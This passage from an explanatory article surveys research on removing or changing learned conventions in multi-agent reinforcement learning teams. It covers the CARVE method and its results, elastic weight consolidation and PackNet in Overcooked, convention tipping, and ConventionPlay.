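Sometimes further training is meant to remove the agents' existing behaviour. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small language-model agent to unlearn a selfish strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Must Change*, studied teams that have to give up a cooperative convention because the rules have changed. In one of their examples, web servers have learned to fetch files from one another, but a new rule forbids sharing some of the files.

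A convention can be hard to remove because it does not belong to any one agent. If robot A has learned to wait at a doorway while robot B goes through, retraining A may just lead B to wait for A. Wu and colleagues therefore describe a convention by its roles, regardless of which agents fill them, as in "one agent blocks the door and another passes soon afterwards".

Their method, CARVE, has four stages:

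1. *Find the decisions responsible.* CARVE replaces agents' actions with plausible alternatives and estimates how much each replacement changes the chance that the convention will occur.
2. *Limit the changes.* It looks for parts of the network that affect the convention strongly and other behaviour only slightly. On average, it altered 13% of the numbers in the actors' networks.
3. *Teach an alternative.* A "teacher" that sees the whole game starts from the old policy and favours actions that earn a high reward without leading to the convention. The agents learn to imitate it.
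4. *Try to bring the convention back.* CARVE tests the team with swapped roles, new starting positions or different partners, and trains it further if the convention reappears too often.

The teacher multiplies the old probability of each joint action by exp(β × expected reward − λ × chance of the convention), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Wu and colleagues normally set λ to 8. Suppose a team has only two joint actions, with the same expected reward, and used to choose the first 90% of the time. The first has a 90% chance of leading to the convention, and the second has a 10% chance. With λ at 8, the teacher would choose the second more than 98% of the time.

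The table shows how often the convention occurred before and after CARVE, in ordinary tests and in the worst of the conditions designed to bring it back. The last column gives the team's reward as a percentage of its original reward, capped at 100%.

| Game | Convention to remove | Ordinary tests | Worst case | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft combat | allies attack the same enemy | 47% → 14% | 88% → 50% | 94% |
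| Overcooked | one player cooks, the other delivers | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 54% |
| Robot flocking | one robot dominates the group | 36% → 16% | 79% → 22% | 100% |
| Robot warehouse | one robot carries, its partner gives way | 88% → 0% | 88% → 0% | 100% |
| Foraging | a fixed pair collects food together | 79% → 0% | 79% → 0% | 94% |

The performance column is essential because a team that has stopped working will also have stopped using the forbidden convention. Wu and colleagues also tried a "shield", which left the agents unchanged but blocked any action that would complete the convention. In Overcooked, the warehouse and the foraging game, the shield eliminated the convention, but the teams earned nothing. Four other training methods had the same result.

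CARVE usually left the teams able to work in another way, but it did not fully remove every convention. The StarCraft teams still attacked the same enemy in half of the worst-case tests. In Overcooked, the average reward fell from 216 to 109, perhaps because dividing the work between a cook and a server was the best way to run that kitchen.

Wu and colleagues did not continue training the edited teams to see whether the old conventions returned. They acknowledge that later training can restore the old convention if the original rewards still make it the single best strategy. Their results show that agents can replace a convention, but testing whether the new one survives would require further training.

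### Too rigid or too flexible

The simplest way to maintain cooperation is to stop the agents from learning, but then they can't adopt a better norm. The agents that settled on planting blue berries, which none of them preferred, would have kept planting them if their learning had stopped. Methods that protect old behaviour without stopping learning can also become too rigid.

Tomilin and colleagues tested this using elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the parts of a network that mattered for earlier tasks. Ordinary EWC keeps adding penalties, while an "online" version lets the old ones fade. On a scale where 1 is the best a single cook could do, ordinary EWC averaged 1.60 over 10 kitchens and the online version averaged 1.55. Over 100 kitchens, ordinary EWC fell to 0.23 because the network could hardly change any more, while the online version still scored 1.45.

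Another method, PackNet, reserved part of the network for each kitchen. It forgot almost nothing and lost little learning speed in the smallest kitchens, so the trade-off is less severe for some methods than for others. But Tomilin and colleagues told the agents which kitchen they were in, whereas a newcomer to a group usually has to infer which norm applies.

A group can also keep an old convention even when every member is able to change. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if they both follow the old convention, 2 each if they both follow a new one, and nothing if they differ. An agent gains by switching only if more than a third of its partners have switched. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments, some with language-model agents, in which a committed minority overturned an established convention, but it describes simulations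 with such agents as still unreliable.

Flexible agents do not necessarily help a group find a better convention. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) points out that agents trained only with inflexible partners learn to follow whatever convention a partner uses, however poor. The researchers instead included training partners that could follow some conventions but not others. Their agents learned to try better conventions and return to the partner's own if it couldn't follow. When paired with partners that knew several conventions, these agents outperformed those trained with existing methods.

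This works well when all the agents share one reward, because a partner has no reason to treat an unexpected move as cheating. In a donation game, a partner might see such an experiment as a defection and retaliate, as many of TESTER's opponents did.
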